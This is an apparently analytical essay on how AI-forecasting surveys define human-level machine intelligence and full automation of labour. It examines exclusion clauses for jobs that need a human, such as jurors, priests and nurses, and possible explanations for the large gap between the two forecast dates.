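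Demand for human carers will also depend on price. An hour of a nurse's company takes an hour however good the technology is, so it will become more expensive relative to things that machines make. A family that would choose a human carer at the same price might not do so at ten times the price. Many people who need care also don't have the choice that these experiments offered. A widow who sees a carer for half an hour a day would be choosing between a robot's company and no company for the rest of the day.

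The AI label's effect doesn't seem to come from poor output. Readers marked down the same words when they thought an AI had written them, and participants chose human sympathy even though they rated the AI's higher. Better AI can make up for the absence of a human but can't provide one. If AI makes people much richer, as Imas expects, more of them will be able to afford the human version. He argues that people spend a growing share of their income on such things as they get richer, which could offset the rise in price.

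Childcare may resist automation longest because moral disapproval affects even parents who don't share it. A mother who thinks a robot would do a good job may still hire a human, because her relatives and neighbours would think badly of her if she didn't. But norms about childcare have changed before. Within living memory, many people disapproved of mothers who left small children at a nursery to go to work.

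None of these studies shows how much human carers could charge, because none offered patients a choice between a nurse and a machine that could do everything a nurse does, at prices they would have to pay. The surveys are also American, and attitudes may differ in countries with many old people and few carers. On present evidence, the preference for humans seems most likely to last for company in serious illness and for the care of small children. It looks much weaker for the lifting, monitoring and record-keeping that fill most of a nurse's shift.

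The preference can also protect jobs only if customers can tell who is serving them. This is a serious problem for therapists who work by text. Readers gave their highest ratings to chatbot replies that they believed a physician had written, so a dishonest company could use a cheap machine and still benefit from the extra value people place on a human. Honest therapists would suffer too. Wenger and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found messages labelled as human less empathetic the more they suspected that AI had edited them. A licence could guarantee that a real therapist is responsible for the conversation, but not that she wrote the messages herself. Nurses and childminders are better protected, because patients and parents can see who is in the room.

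## What the exclusion clauses leave out

Suppose that in 2045 machines do everything for hospital patients except keep the dying company, because dying patients want a person with them. Two forecasters who agree on these facts could still disagree about whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists. One might count keeping patients company as a task that machines can't do, while the other might think the exclusion clause means she should ignore it. Definitions of advanced AI handle such cases very differently, and some don't mention them.

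### Asking for less than everything

One way to keep jobs such as priest and sprinter from delaying a milestone is to define it as the automation of less than all work. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked when a machine could do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person, and 170 people replied. Their question has no exclusion clause and hardly needs one, because "most" already allows for some professions that stay human.

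The definition's weak point is the ambiguous word "most". Müller and Bostrom wrote afterwards that they might have done better to specify whether they meant most professions or the professions that most people work in. Nursing, which employs millions, would count no more than sprinting if every profession had equal weight, but far more if every worker did. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, reused the definition without resolving the ambiguity.

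OpenAI's charter also leaves room for exceptions. It describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", so a profession that earns little barely counts. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, sets a higher bar by requiring AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level".

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the different tasks that people do for pay, at least as well as a typical human. Their definition exempts no tasks, so AI could not reach the 99% milestone if more than 1% of those tasks needed a human.

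Of the 164 people who completed that survey, the researchers classified 15 as answering "never" for the 99% milestones, and six as answering "never" for a collection of specialised systems doing 90% of tasks. At least nine people therefore expected machines to reach 90% but never 99%. They may think that a little paid work will always need a person, or that a little of it is too hard for machines ever to do.

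Some definitions of advanced AI don't mention jobs. A leading question on the forecasting site Metaculus requires a single system to pass for human in a two-hour conversation with suspicious judges, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on exam questions and programming problems. *A Definition of AGI* compares machines with human cognition. Forecasters can answer such questions without considering whether jobs like the priesthood require a human, but we learn less about work from their answers.

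### Two clauses about juries

An exclusion clause matters more when the question does cover all or nearly all work. Grace and colleagues tell respondents to ignore "aspects" of work in which being human is "intrinsically advantageous". Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) used a new definition in *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports a survey they ran mostly in late 2019. Machines must collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, meaning those in the O*NET database, better than the median human paid to do each task in 2019. Respondents should ignore any tasks that are "legally or culturally restricted to humans, such as serving on a jury".

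Both clauses use juries as their example but exclude different things. Grace and colleagues exclude "being accepted as a jury member", which is one aspect of a juror's work, so a machine must still be able to weigh the testimony to meet their milestone. Zhang and colleagues exclude serving on a jury altogether, so their milestone could be met even if machines were very bad at it. Their exclusion makes no practical difference for jurors, since O*NET has no entry for them, but it matters more for clergy, who do have one.

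An exclusion clause also lowers the number of tasks that a percentage threshold requires machines to do. In an economy with 100 tasks, five of which only humans may do, a threshold of more than 90% would require machines to do at least 91 of the other 95. With an exclusion clause, respondents would drop the five restricted tasks, and machines would need to do only 86 of the remaining 95. The clause therefore lets machines fail at five more tasks, and these could be ordinary tasks that are simply difficult.

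The newest of these definitions comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and forecasters with strong records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for the panel as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This definition excludes physical work but not work that needs a human.

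| Source | How much work machines must be able to do | Standard of comparison | What respondents may ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, Walsh | Most professions | A typical human | Nothing, though "most" leaves room |
| Grace and colleagues | Every task, or every occupation | Human workers, on both quality and cost | Aspects of work in which being human is an intrinsic advantage |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 50%, 90% or 99% of paid tasks | A typical human | Nothing |
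| Zhang and colleagues | Over 90% of O*NET tasks | The median human paid for the task | Tasks that law or culture restricts to humans |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | A professional at the 90th percentile, at up to five times the cost | Physical work |

### Removing an aspect, a task or an occupation

A respondent could interpret an exclusion clause in three ways. The aspect reading excludes only the advantage of being human, so machines must still do the rest of the task. The task reading excludes the whole task but keeps the other tasks in the job. The occupation reading excludes the whole job, so a respondent who thinks of priests would leave them out entirely.

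Grace and colleagues' wording supports the aspect reading for both of their milestones, and Zhang and colleagues' wording supports the task reading. No survey's wording supports the occupation reading, but someone could easily adopt it by mistake, particularly just after reading a question about occupations that gives jurors as the example.

The table shows what a machine would still have to do under each reading.

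| Job | Aspect reading | Task reading | Occupation reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror | Follow the testimony, weigh it, argue with others and reach a conclusion | The same, except for giving the verdict. Nothing, if "serving on a jury" is a single task | Nothing |
| Priest | Everything, including performing the rites correctly, whether or not they are valid | Write sermons, teach, counsel people and run the parish | Nothing |
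| Sprinter | Cover 100 metres quickly, which nobody would pay for by itself | Train and give interviews, with no race to train for or talk about | Nothing |
| Nurse | Everything, including finding the right words for a dying patient | Lift, wash, monitor and treat patients, but not keep them company | Nothing |

The aspect reading works well for jurors. It excludes only the eligibility rule, which has nothing to do with a machine's intelligence, and keeps a demanding test of judgment.

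The clause works badly for the sprinter. Without the human, a sprint is the movement of an object over 100 metres in under ten seconds. Motorcycles did that long ago, and robots have now done it on two legs. Yet every professional sprinter still has a job, so it seems more accurate to say that the clause has excluded the whole job than that machines have automated sprinting. Training and keeping fit don't remain as separate tasks, because a sprinter does them only to race.

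The choice of reading matters most for nurses, because they are numerous and much of their work is practical. Under the aspect reading, a machine has to be good at comforting people, and the respondent ignores only the patient's preference for a person. Under the task reading, the machine does not have to comfort anyone. Under the occupation reading, nurses could not delay the milestone even if no machine could safely turn a patient over in bed, though the same task might still count as part of a care assistant's job.

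The task reading includes everything a machine must do under the occupation reading, and the aspect reading includes everything in the task reading. If the quality standard is the same, someone should therefore never give a later date under the occupation reading than under the aspect reading.

### What "feasibility, not adoption" already covers

After their exclusion clause, Grace and colleagues say to think about feasibility, not adoption. This already deals with most legal requirements, which affect whether a system may be used rather than what it can do. Illinois's ban on AI therapy, for example, did not make a good AI therapist harder to build, and Utah's permission for its prescribing system did not make that system more capable. If statutes counted, whether HLMI existed could differ between Utah and Illinois and could change whenever a legislature changed the law.

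Someone who reads the survey closely might disagree. For single tasks, Grace and colleagues call something feasible if a leading lab could implement it within a year, and no lab can put a machine on a jury by itself. But their definition of full automation of labor (FAOL) depends on whether machines "could be built" to do the work. Without any court's permission, engineers could build a machine that weighs evidence and reaches a conclusion. Only its appointment to a jury depends on the law, and that is a question about adoption.

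Moral objections are also usually about adoption, since they concern whether anyone should use the machine. So the jury example is a poor guide to the exclusion clause, which is more useful for constitutive requirements and preferences.

A machine that has never been ill could not be a peer supporter, however willing hospitals were to adopt it. If respondents had only the instruction about feasibility, they would have to say that this occupation will never be automatable, and therefore that FAOL will never arrive. The exclusion clause prevents one small occupation from ruling out FAOL.

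Preferences for humans make it harder to judge whether a machine does a job "better". Whether hospitals use a robot nurse is a question of adoption, but a patient who thinks care from a person is better is making a claim about quality. The instruction about feasibility doesn't settle that, but the exclusion clause does, because it removes the advantage of being human from the comparison.

Zhang and colleagues have more reason to mention the law, because their new definition omits the instruction about feasibility. For nearer milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, they also asked when somebody would achieve them and make the result public, rather than when they would be feasible. This makes a forecast easier to check, but the date then depends on whether anyone chooses to try.

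### When being human counts as quality

Some invented prices show how much the meaning of "better" matters. Ann needs care at night and can have a nurse for $30 an hour or a machine for $5. The machine is better at the practical work, so she values its work at $35 an hour and the nurse's at $25. She would also pay $15 an hour to have a person with her.

| Per hour | Nurse | Machine |
|---|---|---|
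| Value of the practical care | $25 | $35 |
| Value to Ann of having a person | $15 | $0 |
| Total value | $40 | $35 |
| Price | $30 | $5 |
| Value minus price | $10 | $30 |

If we ignore Ann's wish for a person, as the exclusion clause requires, the machine is better ($35 against $25) and cheaper. If her wish counts as part of the quality, the nurse is better ($40 against $35), so machines have not met the standard of doing the work "better and more cheaply". Ann will still hire the machine, because it would leave her $30 better off, compared with $10 for the nurse. If respondents counted such wishes as quality, they might have to say that nursing was not automatable even after every patient like Ann had switched to machines.

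Ben has the same needs, but he would pay $50 an hour for a person's company. The nurse is worth $75 to him and leaves him $45 better off, so he hires her, even though under the clause the machine is still better at the job.

With these prices, a patient who values having a human nurse at less than $10 an hour gets a better service from the machine on any definition. For patients who value it at between $10 and $35, the nurse gives the better service, but they choose the machine. Nurses keep only the patients who value it at more than $35. The exclusion clause makes all three groups irrelevant to the milestone, which is reasonable if we want to measure what machines can do. But the milestone then can't be used to predict how many nurses will have work, because that depends on how many patients are like Ben.

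AI Impacts considers and rejects a test for human-level AI that would call a machine better whenever customers choose it at the going price, because many machines already make things that buyers prefer to the human version. Customers may also choose a worse machine because it is cheaper. If Ann valued the machine's practical care at only $20, it would be worse than the nurse in every respect except price, and she would still choose it.

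### How one occupation could block the 2026 panel's milestone

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition covers every primarily non-physical occupation and allows machines to fail at up to a tenth of the non-physical tasks in each. A single such occupation in which more than a tenth of those tasks need a human would therefore prevent the milestone from being reached.

Radiology shows how small the allowance is. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) points out that O*NET lists 26 tasks for a radiologist besides reading mammograms, such as comforting a worried patient. If all 27 tasks count as non-physical, a machine can fail at no more than two and still count as AGI. If patients will accept only a person to comfort them, give them bad news and talk with them about ending treatment, the machine can do at most 24 of the 27 tasks, or 89%, which is too few.

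Zhang and colleagues allow about the same proportion of failures but count them across the whole economy. In an economy of 1,000 non-physical occupations with 20 tasks each, 99 occupations could stay entirely human under their rule, even without an exclusion clause, because machines would still do over 90% of the 20,000 tasks. A single occupation with three human-only tasks would block the panel's milestone, even if machines could do the other 19,997.

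Excluding physical work doesn't solve this problem. It removes sprinters and most of a nurse's shift, but leaves therapists, judges, politicians and much of what clergy do. These jobs consist largely of talking to people and making decisions about them, and they include many of the clearest cases in which people want a human.

The panellists' judgment would probably keep these exceptions from blocking the milestone. The question resolves when more than half of them agree that AGI exists, and few would likely deny it because of Catholic confession. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post also describes the milestone more loosely, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and no single occupation could block that version. But without a rule for the exceptions, which the question could have included, a panellist forecasting the result has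 to guess how colleagues will treat them decades from now.

The Forecasting Research Institute collected the forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, generalists with unusually good forecasting records, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

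The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they gave a median chance of 80%. That implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. Some of the remaining 20% could reflect occupations that resist automation, but the figure doesn't separate these from doubts about the technology.

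### Whether the wording has changed the forecasts

If respondents paid close attention to these definitions, easier milestones should get earlier dates. Grace and colleagues predicted this for their own, stricter definition of HLMI, but the evidence for it is weak.

The median date from Müller and Bostrom for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040. In 2016, respondents to the stricter question from Grace and colleagues gave a later date, 2061, as might be expected. But early in 2017 Walsh put Müller and Bostrom's easier question to other researchers, and the median answers were 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among robotics experts. These dates were more than 20 years later than Müller and Bostrom's, despite the same wording, and close to the date from Grace and colleagues, whose wording was very different.

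The choice of respondents probably explains more. Of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, 72 came from conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose participants might be expected to think it was near. Grace and colleagues described Walsh's question as almost identical to theirs, although Walsh asked about most professions and they asked about every task.

The 2019 survey supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues relaxed the definition in three ways at once, asking for 90% of tasks instead of all of them, dropping the requirement that machines be cheaper, and excluding whole tasks instead of aspects of tasks. The forecast date for a 50% chance was 2060, compared with 2058 when they analysed the 2016 answers by the same method, and the difference between the two sets of forecasts was not statistically significant.

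They also showed the old wording again to people who had answered in 2016. The 49 whose answers they could match gave 2076, 16 years later than the new respondents gave under the easier definition. This gap can't safely be credited to the wording, because the same 49 people had given 2062 under that wording in 2016. Something else must have changed, and with so few people it may just have been chance.

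All of these comparisons involve different people or different years, so they can't rule out a modest effect. A survey could test for such an effect by showing the exclusion clause to a random half of its respondents. For now, it would be unwise to treat a published forecast date as a considered judgment about priests and jurors. The clauses may matter more when people have to decide whether a milestone has been reached.

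### Can the clause excuse any failure?

Deciding whether HLMI has arrived will be harder if the exclusion clause can be stretched to cover any job machines do badly. Suppose that by 2050 machines can do every job except teaching young children. An AI company announces that HLMI has arrived, arguing that this job is excluded because being human is an intrinsic advantage in teaching six-year-olds. A sceptic replies that the machines are just bad teachers, and the clause gives them no way to settle the argument.

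"Culturally restricted" is the looser of the two phrases. If no machine has ever held a job, custom may be keeping machines out, or machines may not be good enough at it, and these explanations are hard to tell apart from outside. People may also come to see a job as naturally human because machines have always failed at it.

"Intrinsically" is stricter because the advantage must come from being human, not from something humans currently do well. If a traveller prefers a human travel agent because a chatbot invents flights, the agent's advantage isn't intrinsic. But the word doesn't provide a way to distinguish the two kinds of advantage. Before 1997, somebody could have claimed that winning at chess depended on an intrinsically human intuition, which would have excused a weakness that faster computers and better programs later removed.

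A usable criterion would exempt work from an automation milestone only after a machine had passed a blind test. People would receive the work without knowing who did it, and would have to rate the machine's version at least as highly as a good human's. They would then be told who did it and shown the machine's record of mistakes. If some of them still said that they had received something less valuable, or not the service they asked for, then being human would matter in itself for that part of the work, and only that part would be exempt.

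A machine that fails the blind comparison lacks some ability, and the exclusion clause shouldn't excuse that. The record of mistakes is included because someone who learns that a machine wrote her medical advice may trust it less when she suspects an error. If good evidence of its accuracy removes her objection, she wanted reliable advice and didn't need it to come from a human.

This criterion gives sensible results for several of these jobs. Chess programs play better than grandmasters, but a player caught copying a program's moves would lose the title, so winning a human championship is exempt. The parishioners in Detroit noticed nothing wrong with their absolutions, but the Church still held the absolutions invalid, so absolution is exempt too. Running a nuclear reactor probably isn't exempt, because most people's worry about a machine operator is that it might make a mistake.

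For written medical advice, the exemption would cover at most the extra value that readers place on a physician's name. The quality of the advice would still count.

The criterion treats prejudice the same as better reasons for preferring a human. Many patients once preferred male doctors and would have gone on preferring them after seeing equally good work from women. That is a serious objection to letting preferences decide who gets a job. It matters less here because the aim is to measure what machines can do, which doesn't depend on customers' prejudices, and exempting a task does not endorse the reason for keeping it human.

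A more practical difficulty is that patients can tell whether a robot or a person is washing them. Researchers could partly address this by using a robot controlled from another room by either a nurse or software, without telling the patient which. This would separate the wish for a human mind from dislike of a robot's body, though it could not test the value of human touch. Childcare is even harder to study because the important effects may take years to appear. Exceptions for such work should stay provisional until there is better evidence.

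Survey organisers should also list the exempt tasks before they collect forecasts. The list might contain mistakes, but nobody could extend it in 2050 to suit the result. In the dispute over teachers, the company would have to show that children learn at least as much from the machine as from a human teacher, and that parents and pupils rate the machine at least as highly when they meet both only through a screen. If it could show neither, the sceptic would be right that the machines can't yet teach.

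## Whether full capability implies full automation of occupations

Whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) implies full automation of labor (FAOL) depends less on how many jobs need a human than on whether both milestones exempt the same work. Agreeing in advance on which tasks are exempt would also help answer the question.

### The argument step by step

The argument from HLMI to FAOL has three premises and a conclusion.

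1. Machines can do every task, apart from any exempt ones, better and more cheaply than people can.
2. Every occupation consists of tasks.
3. If machines can do all of an occupation's tasks better and more cheaply, they can do the occupation better and more cheaply.
4. Therefore, machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply.

Premise 1 is the definition of HLMI, so anyone who accepts that HLMI has arrived but denies that FAOL has must reject premise 2 or 3.

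A counterexample would be a case where high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has arrived but full automation of labor (FAOL) has not. Jurors looked like such a case only because the list of their tasks left out giving the verdict. If neither milestone exempts verdicts, machines that can't give one can't do every task, so neither HLMI nor FAOL has arrived.

A less obvious weakness in premise 3 is that machines can be cheaper than a worker for each task but more expensive for the whole job. Suppose a handyman charges $30 for a visit, during which he fixes a tap, rehangs a door and changes a lock. Three machines can each do one of these repairs better than he can, for $12 each. Each machine costs less than calling him out for that repair alone, but all three cost $36, so the customer still saves money by hiring him.

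We can defend the premise by counting combinations of tasks as tasks. HLMI then requires machines to do all three repairs in one visit for less than $30. This fits Grace and colleagues' suggestion that an occupation may itself be a complex task. Counting combinations also covers coordinating the machines, which someone has to do if one machine fixes taps and another changes locks.

### When the exemptions have to match

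Let H be the set of tasks exempt from HLMI and H′ the set exempt from FAOL. An occupation counts as automatable if machines can do all of its tasks outside H′. Given premises 2 and 3, HLMI implies FAOL whenever every task in H is also in H′.

- Take any occupation and any of its tasks outside H′. Since H′ contains all of H, the task is also outside H, so under HLMI machines can do it.
- The same goes for the occupation's other tasks outside H′, so the occupation is automatable. We could have chosen any occupation, so all of them are.

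If H is not contained in H′, the guarantee can fail. Suppose absolution is in H but not in H′, and machines can do everything except absolve people. Then HLMI has arrived, because it exempts absolution, but FAOL has not, because a priest's job includes absolution, which machines can't do and FAOL doesn't exempt.

Extra exemptions from FAOL don't weaken the argument. If FAOL exempted absolution and HLMI did not, FAOL could arrive first and HLMI might never arrive.

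### An economy with five occupations

In a hypothetical economy with five occupations, machines can do most of the work better and more cheaply than people, but three tasks need a human.

| Occupation | Tasks machines can do | Tasks that need a human |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picker | Find items and pack them | None |
| Accountant | Prepare accounts and advise clients | None |
| Nurse | Wash and treat patients | Keep dying patients company |
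| Juror | Weigh the evidence | Give the verdict |
| Priest | Write sermons | Give absolution |

If both milestones exempt the three tasks in the last column, machines have reached both. They can do every other task in the five occupations, so all five are automatable.

If only the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exempts jobs that require or favour a human, and the definition of full automation of labour (FAOL) does not, then HLMI has arrived but FAOL has not. Pickers and accountants are automatable, while nurses, jurors and priests are not. This result comes from the change in definition, since the machines are the same as before.

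Now suppose that both milestones exempt the three tasks, but FAOL also requires machines to have replaced the workers. The warehouses have switched to machines, while most companies have kept their accountants out of habit. HLMI has arrived, but FAOL has not, because the accountants still have their jobs. Removing the nurse, the juror and the priest would not change this. When a milestone requires actual replacement, slow adoption can delay it for decades even if no job needs a human.

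### Which case the survey describes

The survey's exclusion clause and its instruction about feasibility apply to both milestones, so its wording describes the case with matching exemptions. The clause exempts aspects of work rather than whole tasks, but the proof also works if H and H′ are sets of aspects. An advantage that humans have in one of a job's tasks is also an advantage in the job, so FAOL exempts everything that HLMI exempts.

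The two questions might still not have matched in practice, because respondents could have read the clause differently. For example, those forecasting HLMI could have left comforting the dying out of what machines had to do, while those forecasting FAOL included it. Nobody would have noticed the inconsistency, since different people answered the two questions.

Someone who relied on AI Impacts' page about the 2023 survey would think that only HLMI had exemptions. The page quotes the exclusion clause for HLMI but not for FAOL. It gives only the last part of the FAOL definition, and the clause comes earlier, where the survey explains what makes a single occupation automatable.

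In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat FAOL as a milestone about actual replacement. The report describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's instruction. Language models drafted most of the report, and the human researchers who checked it did not correct the mistake.

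Actual replacement is still worth forecasting, and it is probably the more important question for most workers. In his 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University argues that no milestone reached in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He could be right even if HLMI entails FAOL, because the survey's definition of FAOL requires only that the machines could be built.

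### What the respondents forecast

If HLMI entails FAOL, FAOL must be at least as likely as HLMI to have arrived by any given year, so it must become 50% likely no later than HLMI does. The table shows the combined forecasts from three rounds of the survey, as reported in Grace and colleagues' preprint.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
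| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the 50% dates | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

In every round, the forecasts are the wrong way round at both levels of probability.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found the gap in the raw responses from 2023, so it doesn't come from the way the organisers combined the answers. Among people who gave a number of years, the median was 20 years to a 50% chance of HLMI and 70 years to a 50% chance of FAOL. Among people who gave probabilities, the median was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, but only a 10% chance of FAOL within 50 years.

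The forecasts in the table date from October 2023 or earlier, and AI progress has made them partly out of date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, although superforecasters and the public did worse. Some newer forecasts predict much earlier dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, but the group leaned towards junior AI professionals who worry about the technology, so it isn't representative of the field.

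The year 2116 is therefore a poor guide to when FAOL will arrive. The gap is still useful evidence of how people read the two questions, because the organisers randomly assigned respondents to them. If AI researchers in 2023 were too pessimistic about progress, that should have affected both groups.

### Do jobs that need a human explain the gap?

An obvious explanation is that "all occupations" made people think of priests, judges and nurses, while "every task" did not. They might have expected machines to master every task by the 2040s, but thought it would take another lifetime before anyone accepted a machine as a priest.

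The exclusion clause should have prevented this, since it appears in both definitions. But respondents may have paid little attention to it, so the explanation is worth checking against their other answers.

When respondents suggested which occupations would be automated last, the five most popular groups received 312 suggestions. Of these, 217 were in computing, science or management. The other 95 were in healthcare or in arts, entertainment and sports, where a preference for humans is a more plausible reason. Some of those 95 may still have been based on difficulty, such as the manual skill a surgeon needs.

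This weakens the explanation whether or not people followed the clause. If they followed it, they set aside the advantage of being human, so that advantage couldn't have made their date for FAOL later. If they ignored it, we would expect many to have named clergy or judges, but neither job is in any of the five groups.

The 2016 answers about AI researchers are stronger evidence. Few people would want to keep AI research human for its own sake, and HLMI by definition includes every task in it. But respondents expected AI research to be automated long after HLMI, as Grace and colleagues show in a breakdown by where respondents studied as undergraduates.

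| Years from 2016 to a 50% chance | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 30 | 74 |
| AI researcher automatable | 109 | 124 |
| FAOL | 104 | 169 |

Respondents who had studied in North America put the automation of AI researchers about halfway between HLMI and FAOL. Those who had studied in Asia put it slightly after FAOL, which is inconsistent because FAOL includes AI research. These groups are small (only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016), and later respondents gave an earlier date for AI researchers. Still, people gave later dates when asked about an occupation, even one with no special need for a human.

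The change in the FAOL date between 2022 and 2023 also counts against the explanation. The date moved 48 years earlier in just over a year, during which ChatGPT came out. A chatbot that writes good essays is a reason to expect more capable machines, but it gives little reason to think the Catholic Church will accept a machine's absolution that much sooner. If jobs like the priesthood determined the date, it should have moved much less.

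Few respondents seem to have thought FAOL was impossible. The organisers recorded "never" as 100 million years. In Adamczewski's figures, the mean time to a 90% chance of FAOL is about a million years, which is roughly what we would see if 1% of respondents had answered "never". Anyone who ignored the clause and believed that a few jobs would always need a human should have answered "never".

### What can be said for the explanation

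Respondents may have followed the clause at first and then forgotten it. They read it before considering four named occupations and one of their own choice, and only then reached the question about all occupations. The final part of the definition also refers to "any occupation" without repeating the exception. A respondent could have followed the instructions when naming mathematician as the last job to be automated, then thought of priests when asked about all occupations.

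The spread of answers is consistent with people having read the FAOL question in different ways. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, the probabilities people gave for FAOL form two large clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. The HLMI forecasts never split so sharply. Perhaps the people near 100% considered only what machines could do, while those near zero also required society to hand over the last few jobs. But the clusters could just as well come from people who read the question the same way and disagreed about the technology.

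The existing data might show which is more likely. Respondents also gave dates for the occupations they had named, and AI Impacts has published all the anonymised responses. Researchers could compare the FAOL dates given by people who named a job such as priest with those given by people who named a job such as mathematician. Much later dates from the first group would suggest that jobs that need a human matter more. Researchers could also check how often people dated FAOL long after the occupation they had named as one of the last. Anyone who did so must have had another job or obstacle in mind.

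The evidence suggests that jobs needing a human explain at most a modest part of the gap. This conclusion rests mainly on the 2016 figures for AI researchers, and a similar breakdown of the later rounds could strengthen or weaken it.

### Other explanations

In both versions of their article on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They offer several possible explanations, which differ slightly between the two versions.

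One difference between the questions is that only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Even if HLMI entails FAOL, a consistent person could give FAOL a later date if they expected a war or another disaster to delay research.

For that disaster to explain the forecasts, respondents would have needed to think a major disruption to science before 2047 was more than 60% likely. They gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 if science was undisrupted, so on the same assumption FAOL should have had at least a 50% chance by then. FAOL's overall chance by 2047 should therefore have been at least half the chance of avoiding disruption. When Adamczewski reran the original method, FAOL reached 20% only in 2051, so its chance by 2047 was a little under 20%, and the chance of avoiding disruption had to be below 40%.

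Few respondents seem to have been that pessimistic. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment within 100 years was 5%. Science could suffer in many less extreme ways, so this doesn't rule out the explanation, but disruption probably accounts for only part of the gap.

In the preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work when they considered occupations, but not when they considered tasks. "Every task" does sound more like desk work than "every occupation" does. However, respondents' forecasts for particular physical jobs were not especially late. In 2023 they gave an even chance that a machine could install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, well before their date for HLMI. In 2016, depending on where they had studied, respondents expected truck driving to become automatable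 in 10 to 13 years and surgery in 31 to 46. A machine that could do all physical work would have to be far more versatile than one that could do any of these jobs, but it is hard to see why building it would take until the next century.

The order of the questions may have had a larger effect. The FAOL group had just tried to think of the hardest job for a machine, while the HLMI group had not. It is harder to agree that machines will do "every task" by some date after considering how a machine would do a specific job, such as running a laboratory. If this explanation is right, the FAOL group gave the more careful forecast, and the HLMI date is too early given what respondents believed at the time.

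That could help to explain why the answers about AI researchers were so late, since that question also made people picture a particular job. However, a third method in the 2023 survey supports the earlier HLMI date. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and the organisers projected this rate forwards. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. But like the HLMI question, this method doesn't require anyone to imagine the hardest remaining work, which may explain why the two results are close.

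Grace and colleagues also mention, again only in the preprint, that their experience of testing the questions made them think people may have read adoption into the FAOL question despite the instruction. The word "automation" may encourage this mistake, because people normally say a job has been automated when machines are doing it, not when someone could build a machine to do it. RAND's researchers later made the same mistake in print, with the definition available to them, which makes it more plausible that survey respondents made it in a hurry. The mistake would also explain the late dates for AI researchers even if no job needed a human, much as the accountants delay FAOL in the five-job economy.

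The journal version drops the points about physical work and adoption, and adds that participants may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the organisers do. For example, someone might think that a good manager does more than the sum of a manager's tasks. Respondents who thought this would be rejecting premise 2 or premise 3, so their answers would be consistent.

Forecasts can change a lot when the same question is asked in a different form. In 2023, people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, while people who gave years for fixed probabilities implied 17 years. So no single feature of the wording has to explain the whole gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts.

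### Should forecasters combine the two dates?

Adamczewski treats the two questions as different ways of asking the same thing and pools the answers with equal weight. With his other changes to the method, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, but he worries that without it people pick the date they like. Of seven academic articles he found that cited either result, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

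Pooling makes sense if the gap is a quirk of wording, since neither version is then more trustworthy. It makes less sense if many of the FAOL group were forecasting adoption, because the 2073 date would then average when machines will be able to do the work with when people will let them, and wouldn't be a good estimate of either. Until we know which is true, it seems safer to report the two dates separately and say that they conflict.

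### An experiment that would help to decide

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the exclusion clause in these questions. The simplest version would show the clause to only a random half of the respondents. This wouldn't be enough, because if the clause made no difference, jobs that need a human might not matter to people's forecasts, or people might not have read the clause.

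Adding a third group would distinguish between these possibilities. Before giving a date, its members would go through a list of jobs, including jurors, priests, athletes and nurses, and mark any work they were leaving out because being human matters in itself. After that, the clause excluding such work would be hard to overlook. The table shows how their FAOL date should compare with the date given under the current wording.

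| What is true of respondents | Without the clause | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| They notice the clause and follow it, but would otherwise count jobs that need a human | Later | No change |
| They overlook the clause and count those jobs | No change | Earlier |
| Those jobs hardly affect their forecasts | No change | No change |

Only the second row would mean that jobs needing a human explain the existing gap, and the size of the change would show how much of it they explain.

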